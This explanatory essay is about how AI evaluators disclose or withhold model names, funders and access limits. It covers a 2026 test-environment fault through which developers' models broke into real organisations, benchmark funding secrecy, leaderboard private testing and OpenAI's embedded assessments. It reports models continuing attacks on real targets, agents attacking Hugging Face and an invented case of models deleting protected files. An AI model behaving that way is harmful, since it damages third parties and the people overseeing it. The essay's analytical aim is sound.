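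Commercial AI evaluators often name the models they test. Irregular named GPT-5 in its assessment of that model, and in February 2026 it named Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in a study of how predictable chatbot-generated passwords are. Vals AI names the models in its public rankings. But Irregular also worked with AISI on a 2026 study of how large a budget cyber tests need, and AISI's summary of that study refers only to "recent Large Language Models".

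These examples suggest that a commercial evaluator can name a product when anyone can buy it or when its developer agrees. They don't show how often such firms omit names, since a firm's website lists only what it chose or was allowed to publish. Irregular disclosed much less about its clients when its own tests went wrong.

### An unnamed evaluator

A developer that credits a test to "external experts" protects those experts from blame and public pressure. It also stops readers from looking up the experts' earlier work or business ties. If two developers rely on the same unnamed firm, their reports can look like independent evidence even though a single mistake by that firm could have affected both.

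A series of accidents in 2026 showed how much can depend on the evaluator's name. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of what the company called a misunderstanding with its testing partner.

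Anthropic named that partner, Irregular, from the start. Hamit (2026) reported the name by the next day in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI and Meta named Irregular within a week. Google's case didn't become public until September.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Irregular's role, and the models Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model |
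| By August 5 | OpenAI | Irregular's role |
| August 5 | Meta | Irregular's role, and "one of its models" |
| By August 5 | The Information, citing sources | Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1 |
| August 7 | Irregular | Declined to say whether other clients were affected |
| September 18 | Google, in a Bloomberg report | Gemini had broken into three companies' systems |
| By September 19 | Irregular | All four developers' cases were part of the same issue |

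The private warnings went out much earlier. Anthropic found its three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular on July 27. According to OpenAI, Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that it told the relevant developers in late July. In Anthropic's case, though, the developer told the evaluator, and Anthropic's review may well have prompted the other warnings.

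If Irregular did warn Google in late July, it already knew of a fourth case when reporters asked about one. On August 5, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quoted an Irregular spokesperson as saying that Meta's incident was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed and that there were "no current open issues". Two days later, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked whether only the three known developers were affected. The spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and gave no further details. The company didn't clarify whether "issues" meant faults in its test environment or incidents not yet made public.

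Later in the summer, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explained that the company had timed its post so that it and "some of the relevant parties" could complete their disclosures. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and didn't give the total number of incidents.

Irregular had reasons to wait before naming Google. Contracts like OpenAI's supplier agreement make almost everything an evaluator learns about its client confidential, and an early announcement could have exposed the breached companies before they had secured their systems. But neither reason required Irregular to hide the number of clients involved. It could have said in August that the fault had affected four developers, three of which had made announcements. Readers would then have known that the list of named developers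 was incomplete, although journalists would have guessed at the fourth, since few companies build frontier models.

The press filled in several of the gaps. The Information identified Meta's model, The Record established that Irregular wouldn't rule out more cases, and Bloomberg reported Google's confirmation. Constantin argues that the cases look different once readers know that they have one cause. Four companies losing control of four models seems to show what the models can do, but the cause was a single faulty test environment, so the story is about checking suppliers. She is right, but readers could see this before September. Her own publication had linked Irregular to three of the developers in August, which it could do because all three had named it. If each had written "an external testing partner", the common cause would have been much harder to find.

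The models' behaviour still matters despite the common cause. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, whereas the internal model stopped. Readers need the models' names to understand this difference and Irregular's name to understand the common cause.

Anthropic had good reason not to name the three organisations that its models broke into. They had never agreed to take part in a test, and publicity could have drawn other attackers. Anthropic also held back most of the transcripts to protect them. By July 30 it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third. Without the names, readers can't ask the organisations to confirm or dispute Anthropic's account. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts,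 which would partly make up for this.

Hiding the name of an evaluation company is much harder to justify. Individual testers may need anonymity if they work on weapons or receive threats, but a report can leave out their names and still give their employer's. A developer that cites an outside test as evidence of safety is asking readers to trust the company that ran it, so readers need to know which company that was.

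### An unnamed funder

A report can name the model and the evaluator, describe the test in full, and still leave out who paid for it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, did this with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it launched in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, most of which were unpublished, and the best models could solve fewer than 2% of them.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Few people seem to have noticed until January, when a LessWrong user called meemi wrote that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access to the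 benchmark. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the dataset. The restriction lasted until around the time of o3's announcement. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

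Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. For another 50 problems, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions, so that Epoch could check for an unfair advantage. Epoch also promised to be more open with contributors about funding and access in future.

In December, people who read about o3's score had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the test, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was false. The secrecy mainly protected OpenAI, which could present its result on what looked like an entirely independent benchmark. It somewhat damaged Epoch's reputation and kept contributors from making an informed choice about whom they were working for.

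The contract's ban on disclosing access did at least as much damage as its ban on naming the funder. If Epoch could have written that "an AI developer paid for this benchmark and can see most of the answers", readers would have known to treat developers' own scores with care, even without OpenAI's name.

A similar sentence would help an evaluator that has agreed not to name the developer it tested. If that developer is also its client, the evaluator can write that "the developer of the model paid for this work" and add whether the developer saw the tasks or reviewed the text. This reveals almost nothing about which company it was. A private donor with no stake in AI has a better claim to anonymity than a developer, and the evaluator can state what kind of donor it was and that the donor had no part in the work. An evaluator whose contract forbids even describing the funder should ask to have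 that term removed before it starts testing, because readers will otherwise assume that nobody with an interest in the result paid for it.

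## How to check a result when the tested model is not named

Readers who don't know which model an evaluator tested can still work out how much the result is worth. They can do this in five steps:

1. Find out what kind of model the evaluator tested, and when.
2. Look for the number of models and the number of runs on each.
3. Ask which results are missing.
4. Repeat the test on models that anyone can use.
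5. Write down the strongest claim that the evidence still supports.

Suppose the invented firm Northgate Testing follows its report on false claims of success with this one:

> We ran an office assistant test on five frontier models, 200 times each. In 10% of runs, the model deleted files the user had asked it to keep.

### What the evaluator tested, and when

Northgate gives no date and leaves out whether customers could buy the five models. Both matter because developers often change a model before releasing it and may replace it within months. An evaluator can usually state the quarter in which it ran the test, whether the models were on sale and whether their safeguards were on, without revealing whose models they were. It may have to be vaguer about the date for an unreleased model, since few companies have a launch coming up in any one month and the date could identify the developer.

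Even a product name may not identify the exact model tested. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and its leaderboard ranks models by these votes. In April 2025 it listed a version of Meta's Llama 4 that differed from the one Meta had released, so anyone who checked the ranking with the public version was trying a different model. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, then called LMArena, who wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

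The operators, now called Arena, have since added a safeguard. Under Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score listed shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. An evaluator could publish a similar confirmation about a model it can't name, or leave a sealed record of the model's identity with someone else.

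The date of a score can matter even when the model's name stays the same. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 Arena recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from July 1 onwards. A reader comparing an older copy of the leaderboard with a newer one would find two scores for the same model name.

### How many models, and how many runs

Like the DEF CON figure, Northgate's pooled figure doesn't show how the failures were distributed among the models. Each of the five models could have deleted files in 20 of its 200 runs (10%), or one model could have done so in 100 of its runs (50%) and the other four in none. In the second case, a customer using the bad model could solve the problem by switching to any of the others.

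When every model has the same number of runs, the worst model's failure rate can't be higher than the pooled rate multiplied by the number of models. For Northgate, that limit is 5 × 10%, or 50%. With unequal runs, the limit may not hold. A model with only 100 of the 1,000 runs could have failed in all of them, and if one model had 900, the pooled rate would mostly describe that model.

Pooled figures are even harder to compare over time. If Northgate tests five models again next year and reports 6%, the models may have improved, or Northgate may have replaced the worst one with another developer's model.

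Differences between models can be large. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, published separate results for each model after a challenge with AISI. Attacks succeeded in 1.47% of chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, 2.41% with GPT-4o and 6.49% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A pooled figure could have shown that contestants broke every model many times, but it would have hidden that attacks on the Llama model succeeded more than four times as often as attacks on Claude.

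An evaluator that can't name the models can still give the highest and lowest rates. A reported range of 0% to 50% would show Northgate's readers that the problem was very uneven. They also need to know how many different tasks the runs covered, because 200 runs of one task show only how a model handles that task.

### Which results are missing

Selective disclosure can make a result look better even if every published number is correct. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 60 on some test, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing one variant would give a score of 60 on average, while testing all ten and publishing only the highest score would give about 63.1.

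The extra 3.1 points come from the expected highest value of ten random draws. If the noise follows a normal distribution, that value is 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and 1.54 × 2 is about 3.1. The advantage grows with the number of variants, though ever more slowly:

| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best score, in standard deviations | Lead when the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
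| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

An evaluator looking for an alarming result could use the same method in reverse. In its first report, Northgate found that an unnamed model made false claims in 11 of 60 tasks, or 18%. Suppose it had tested six models, each of which makes false claims in 12% of tasks on average. By chance, the worst of the six would be expected to score about 17%, so Northgate could have published a figure close to its 18% by reporting only that model.

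The evaluator can correct this by testing the chosen variant again and publishing only the new score. The variant was not chosen for its new score, so in the first example its expected score falls back to 60. Without a new test, readers need to know at least how many variants or models the evaluator tried, which the evaluator can report without naming any of them.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

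Outsiders usually cannot see selective disclosure, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for it at Chatbot Arena by combining data on about two million votes with leaderboard records covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models.

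Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. It leaves these tests out of its public data, so Singh and colleagues looked for them with a program that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. The program prompted the models to identify themselves in 5,864 comparisons. Arena discards votes when a response reveals the model's identity, so these prompts should not have affected the rankings.

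The researchers used the replies to attribute 64 private models to ten organisations, but could not identify another 14. They attributed 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. None of the private models came from an academic laboratory.

A model's output about its own origin is imperfect evidence. A variant called "kronus" named Meta as its maker 73 times, but the researchers had only one reply from "unicorn-engine-4". A few models that LMArena was running gave OpenAI or Google as their maker, and the researchers reassigned them only because they recognised the names. Another company's model built on Llama might also name Meta. Some of the 27 attributions could therefore be wrong. The total is still plausible, given that the variants were tested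 before Meta's launch, and LMArena did not dispute it in its reply to the paper.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. They showed that Meta had the chance to pick the best of many variants, but not which one it picked or how much it gained. They used simulations and a small experiment to estimate the possible gain.

Arena's scores work like chess ratings. Excluding ties, a model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of comparisons, and one that leads by 50 points should win about 57%. The paper gives inconsistent estimates of how much a developer gains by testing multiple variants. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

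The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the 100-point figure came from a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that used an arbitrarily chosen spread. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. With that gain, a model would win fewer than 52% of comparisons against an equally good model. LMArena added that the gain fades as new votes come in, and that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped.

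LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. The larger disagreement is about how much the private variants differ in quality. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that 3,000 votes leave noise of about 6.3 points. If all 50 variants are identical, their approximate formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, and the more exact multiplier of 2.25 gives about 14, which is not far from LMArena's 11.

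If the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 56. Noise accounts for about 9% of the variance in this example, so about 5 of the 56 points would be luck. The rest would be real, because the developer would usually have picked a better variant. This supports LMArena's argument that any large gain has to come from a better model. But "better" here means better at winning Arena votes, and a developer allowed only one submission would still be at a disadvantage.

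Private testing could help a developer in another way, because LMArena shares conversation data with developers that test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. On a test made from Arena questions, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The added data didn't improve the model's score on a general knowledge test. LMArena objected that the Arena-based test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself.

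The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. Singh and colleagues called it "unstated", and LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024. Willison (2024) quoted the part about anonymous testing in April 2024, which supports LMArena on that point. However, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier policy had not made this clear.

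LMArena did so in its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, which also introduced a "preliminary" label for the score of any model that a developer had first tested anonymously. The label stays until enough people have voted after the model's release. In its earlier reply, LMArena had planned to label a score only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The new rule covers more models but does not specify the number of votes.

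Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a developer could test. Arena's 2026 policy requires neither. A developer still receives the results for an unreleased model privately and can withdraw the model during testing, but Arena won't stop a test of a public model once it has begun. New votes after release should remove most of the luck from a winning score, but readers still don't learn how many variants lost.

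### Reports that never appear

Sometimes an entire report is missing. In autumn 2024, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia, hosted a red-teaming exercise. *Red Teaming 2*, a participant's post on a Williams College blog, reports that the organisers invited the 30 best scorers from an earlier round of more than 500 people. The 30 attacked four AI systems, including chatbots and a video avatar generator.

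In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant wrote that the report on the vulnerabilities they had found "was never published". WIRED covered the story in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises its account. The unpublished report concerned work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Participants got some systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks, and they reportedly found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

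Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The participant's post is direct evidence that the report was not published, but the claim of a political motive comes from sources WIRED did not name. If those sources are right, the decision had nothing to do with any developer, so it is not evidence that one developer's product did especially badly.

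NIST's publications alone give an incomplete picture. In November 2025, NIST issued *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, in which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a related pilot that tested seven AI applications from five organisations. A reader who found this report would have had no reason to suspect that another was missing. Some material from the Arlington exercise had been published elsewhere a month earlier, in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which discusses the design and findings of three public exercises.

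WIRED could report this case because people who knew about it were willing to talk. Readers can look for traces of other missing reports in calls for participants, conference programmes and the acknowledgments in a developer's system card, but a private test by a commercial evaluator may leave none. The best question to ask the evaluator is how many assessments it completed in the past year and how many it published. These numbers would reveal little about any client, and a large gap between them would mean that readers are seeing only a selection of the results.

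### Repeating the test and guessing the model

If an evaluator publishes its tasks and scoring rules, anyone can try them on public models. Finding the same failure in a public model shows that the failure is real and that the test can detect it. Not finding it is much weaker evidence, because the unnamed model may be different or the evaluator may have used other settings.

A single score is a poor guide to which model was tested. Suppose an unnamed model passes 60% of 200 tasks. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves such a figure, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. If a reader then tests a public model on another 200 tasks of the same kind, its score will have about the same standard error. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of 3.5² + 3.5², or about 4.9 points.

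Two independent measurements of the same model could therefore easily differ by up to 10 points. Any public model that scores between 50% and 70% is a possible match, and there may be many such models. Narrowing the range to 2 points either way would require about 4,600 tasks in each measurement.

Readers can make a much better match in several situations:

- The anonymous score and the public score come from the same measurement. If an evaluator reports 61.5% for an unnamed model and a developer's system card gives 61.5% for the same test, chance doesn't come into the comparison. Two or three such matches would leave little doubt.
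- The evaluator gives one model's scores on several different tests. Few public models may fit all of them, which is how a code name like those AISI used in 2024 can weaken anonymity. The tests need to measure different abilities, because a model that does well on one programming test will probably do well on the next.
- The evaluator publishes the result of every task. Two unrelated models that each pass 60% of the tasks would agree on 52% of them by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Real models agree more often, because some tasks are hard for all of them, so a reader should check whether the suspected model fits clearly better than its rivals.
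- The transcripts contain clues, such as the model's name for itself, the wording of its refusals or a tool that only one company offers.

Publishing transcripts and task results lets readers check a finding but also helps them identify the model. Removing the company's name from the transcripts may not prevent this.

Weak anonymity can be worse than either naming the developer or hiding its identity properly. On the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 private variants to "one provider", but the abstract of the earlier version, which is still online, names Meta. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* refers to NIST in one passage as "a prominent national metrology institution", under a heading that includes the name NIST.

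When readers can't look up which model was tested and have only clues, a rival or a journalist can still make a good guess, so the developer gets little protection. But a guess isn't enough for a customer to cancel a contract or a regulator to open a case. The developer can't correct a mistake in the report without confirming that the model is its own, and if the guess is wrong, another company takes the blame. Before publishing, an evaluator could ask a few outsiders to identify the model from the draft. If they quickly get it right, the evaluator should remove more detail or ask the developer for permission to name it.

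### What a reader can still conclude

Northgate's report on deleted files supports a weaker claim than its 10% suggests. At least one of the five models deleted protected files in 10% or more of its runs, because an average can't be higher than the highest figure in it. Readers can be sure of this if they trust Northgate's count, even though they don't know which model it was or how the others did. Other claims survive to different degrees:

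| Claim | What remains without the models' names |
|---|---|
| AI models can delete files against instructions | Most of it. One clear case is enough, and other testers can look for more |
| This test detects the problem | Nearly all of it, if Northgate publishes the method and others can use it on public models |
| Frontier models fail in about 10% of runs | Little. Readers don't know how Northgate chose the five models or how much they differ |
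| One developer's models are safer than another's | Nothing |
| A given product is safe to use | Nothing, because the product may not be among the five |

The top two claims remain credible because other people can test them without knowing which models Northgate used. Until someone tests them, readers have to rely on the transcripts and on Northgate's honesty for evidence that the failure exists.

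If Northgate had found no deletions in 1,000 runs, the observed failure rate would be 0% for each model as well as for the group. But 200 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, or 15 unwanted deletions per 1,000 jobs. A business that wants to rely on the result would still have to run the test on its own product, since it can't tell whether Northgate tested that one.

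## How to report redactions and limits on access

A report's statement of limits lists what the evaluator could not see, test or publish. The same finding can deserve a lot of trust or very little depending on those limits. Readers can repeat a test on public models or work out the limits of a pooled figure by themselves, but they can't find out what a developer refused to show the evaluator unless the evaluator tells them.

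Suppose an invented firm, Northgate Testing, sends three people into a developer's offices for six days. It then reports that in 4,000 transcripts it found no attempt by the model to switch off its own monitoring.

How informative this result is depends first on who chose the transcripts. If Northgate drew them at random from a store of 2 million, finding no cases gives a useful upper limit: the true rate could still be about 3 in 4,000, or about 1,500 attempts in the whole store. If the developer picked the transcripts, readers can't calculate any limit, because the developer may have picked weeks with few attempts, perhaps without meaning to.

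Time also limits what evaluators can review. If three people read 4,000 transcripts in six days, each would get through about 220 a day. Nobody reads that many long transcripts carefully, so the report's readers need to know whether software did most of the reading and how often a person checked it.

Northgate should list what it saw, along with what it asked for and didn't get. If the developer refused to hand over transcripts of its staff using the model, the finding covers only tests. If Northgate never asked for them, the gap is Northgate's fault, and readers may reasonably wonder what else it overlooked.

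Northgate should describe the kind of material that was redacted, give the developer's reason and say which conclusions readers can no longer check. A count of redactions is almost useless, because "The developer removed three passages" could refer to three server names or the three worst incidents. Northgate should also disclose who funded the evaluation, including through free model access, and what the developer asked it to change after reading a draft. If the report only thanks the developer for its feedback, readers can't tell whether the developer corrected a date or had "frequent" changed to "occasional".

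### What 20 evaluation reports left out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for this kind of information. They collected the reporting recommendations from 25 earlier papers on AI evaluation and interviewed ten people who design, write or study evaluations. The resulting card has nine fields. An evaluator can publish it separately or add the same details to an ordinary report.

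They then scored 20 frontier-model reports that developers and outside evaluators issued between October 2023 and February 2025. For each field, a report received 2 points for a full account, 1 for a minimal account and 0 for none. The table shows how many reports scored 2 and how many scored 0.

| Field | What the evaluator should explain | Reports with nothing | Reports with a full account |
|---|---|---|---|
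| Justification | Why it chose these methods and measures | 2 | 4 |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the test to reflect real use | 8 | 0 |
| Limitations | What weakens the findings or narrows their reach | 2 | 8 |
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 8 | 3 |
| What | The system tested, the purpose, and when the results go out of date | 0 | 5 |
| How | The procedure and how to read the scores | 0 | 3 |
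| Access and resources | The level of access, computing power, time and money | 13 | 0 |
| Integrity | How the evaluator got the job, its pay and its contract terms | 17 | 0 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to send corrections | 2 | 4 |

All 20 reports describe the test at least briefly, but most omit the conditions the evaluators worked under. Readers need to know those conditions to judge an outside assessment.

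Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research or government institutes), and all seven scored zero on integrity. The three reports that scored above zero were developers' own papers. According to Staufer and colleagues, their integrity disclosures mostly covered contracts with people hired to provide human comparison scores, not with the evaluation team.

A paragraph headed "limitations" can still leave out important information. Eighteen of the 20 reports discussed limitations in some form, but OpenAI's system card for o1, for example, described what the tests left out, such as classified information, rather than weaknesses in the procedure. None of the 20 explained what change to the model would make the report's results obsolete.

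The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the work, so a report whose authors admit that nobody reviewed it, and explain why, gets full marks for that part. The three-point scale also hides large differences between reports. All of these reports predate the embedded assessments of 2026. A dishonest evaluator could fill in all nine fields, since the card provides no way to check the answers, but making a false statement about a fee is riskier than leaving the fee out.

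One interviewee said evaluators leave so much out because they lack time and believe technical detail is enough to show that an evaluation is good. Contracts are probably another cause, since OpenAI's published wording for suppliers makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Developers weren't asking for the information either. None of the six company safety policies that Staufer and colleagues examined covered reporting on evaluators' access.

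### What an evaluator may choose to withhold

Canada's federal department for industry and science (ISED) has issued shorter guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, as part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. The guidance sets five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

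ISED is more specific than Staufer and colleagues about numbers. It calls for a confidence interval, the range where the score would be expected to fall on similar questions, in almost every evaluation. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. Northgate's first report gives 11 false claims in 60 tasks, a rate with an interval of about 11% to 30%. Northgate could add that range to the report without revealing anything about the developer.

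The guidance also recommends "selective disclosure", by which ISED means withholding dangerous details and test questions, not choosing which results to report based on their outcome. It suggests deciding separately what to withhold from each of three audiences. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs the full method to fix the problem. Government institutes may receive it under controls. The public should get a general description that attackers can't use. An evaluator that follows this advice can name the recipients of the fuller version, so readers know that somebody else has seen the evidence.

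All of this concerns what an evaluator decides to withhold. ISED's minimum disclosures don't include the access a developer refused or the passages it removed. These restrictions rarely come up for someone testing a public model on a paid account, but they may be the most important limits for a team working inside a developer.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research faced limits on access in summer 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

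The three researchers had far more material than they could read. They disclosed in their report that they had "to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, and that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

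Unlike a bare list of findings, this admission helps readers judge which findings are more reliable. A researcher can open a transcript that an AI agent wrongly flagged and see the mistake, but nobody has a reason to open one where the agent overlooked something. What the team found and checked by hand is therefore much more reliable than any statement that something did not happen.

Mother Jones calls the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair. But the magazine's best evidence for this comes from the investigators themselves. They were just as open about how concern for future access had affected their drafting. (Mother Jones has an interest to declare as well, and does so at the end of its article: its parent company is suing OpenAI.)

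### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part is a four-month pilot in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

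OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes this agreement as essential and calls it "meta-transparency". Apollo plans two reports, one on the question about training and one on the other three questions. Each will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess, according to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

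Before the analysis, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo's staff if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because the data could make the company look bad. Before publication, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

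This is a large improvement on OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025, which required written approval before publication in most cases. But a rule about motives is hard to enforce. A training log can be embarrassing and also contain a real trade secret, and if OpenAI cites the secret when removing it, nobody outside can show that embarrassment was the deciding reason. Apollo could still publish its conclusion, but without the log that supports it. Recording the reason OpenAI gave for each cut would reduce this problem. Readers might accept "intellectual property" as a reason for removing a training method, but they would be right to question it if OpenAI had removed a count of failures.

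There is a separate rule for what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in May. Three things could happen:

- OpenAI attests that this is true, and Apollo publishes it.
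- OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds a two-week gap in the monitoring records. Apollo can publish the gap on the strength of the records, unless OpenAI has grounds to redact them.
- OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no records. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer can be wrong or repeating a rumour. In the third case, though, readers would learn that something about monitoring remained unconfirmed but might never guess how serious it was.

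The engineer might never get to mention it. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

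### How the other three agreements differ

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and employees, for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of monitoring planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings |
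| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts, for six weeks | One report on released models, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce has made the clearest promise to report refused requests for access. During the pilot, it can ask OpenAI for more access, and OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI also approved the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

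If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings. This matters because Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it cannot publish results about that model. The public report could therefore be reassuring about released models while the committee receives worse findings about an internal one.

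METR may set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed. METR had written in October that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Because METR published its proposal before the agreement, readers can see how the agreed scope differs from what it wanted. Any evaluator could publish its proposal in advance, and the only drawback might be some lost goodwill.

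Goodfire's role is the least like an outside assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know about OpenAI's interest in buying it, even though the refusal could be a sign of independence. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

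OpenAI presents the four assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, ITPro reported. Critics compare them with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to that. In a statement to NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are reasonable, but the current access still falls short of what Altman promised.

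### The dispute over Apollo's scope

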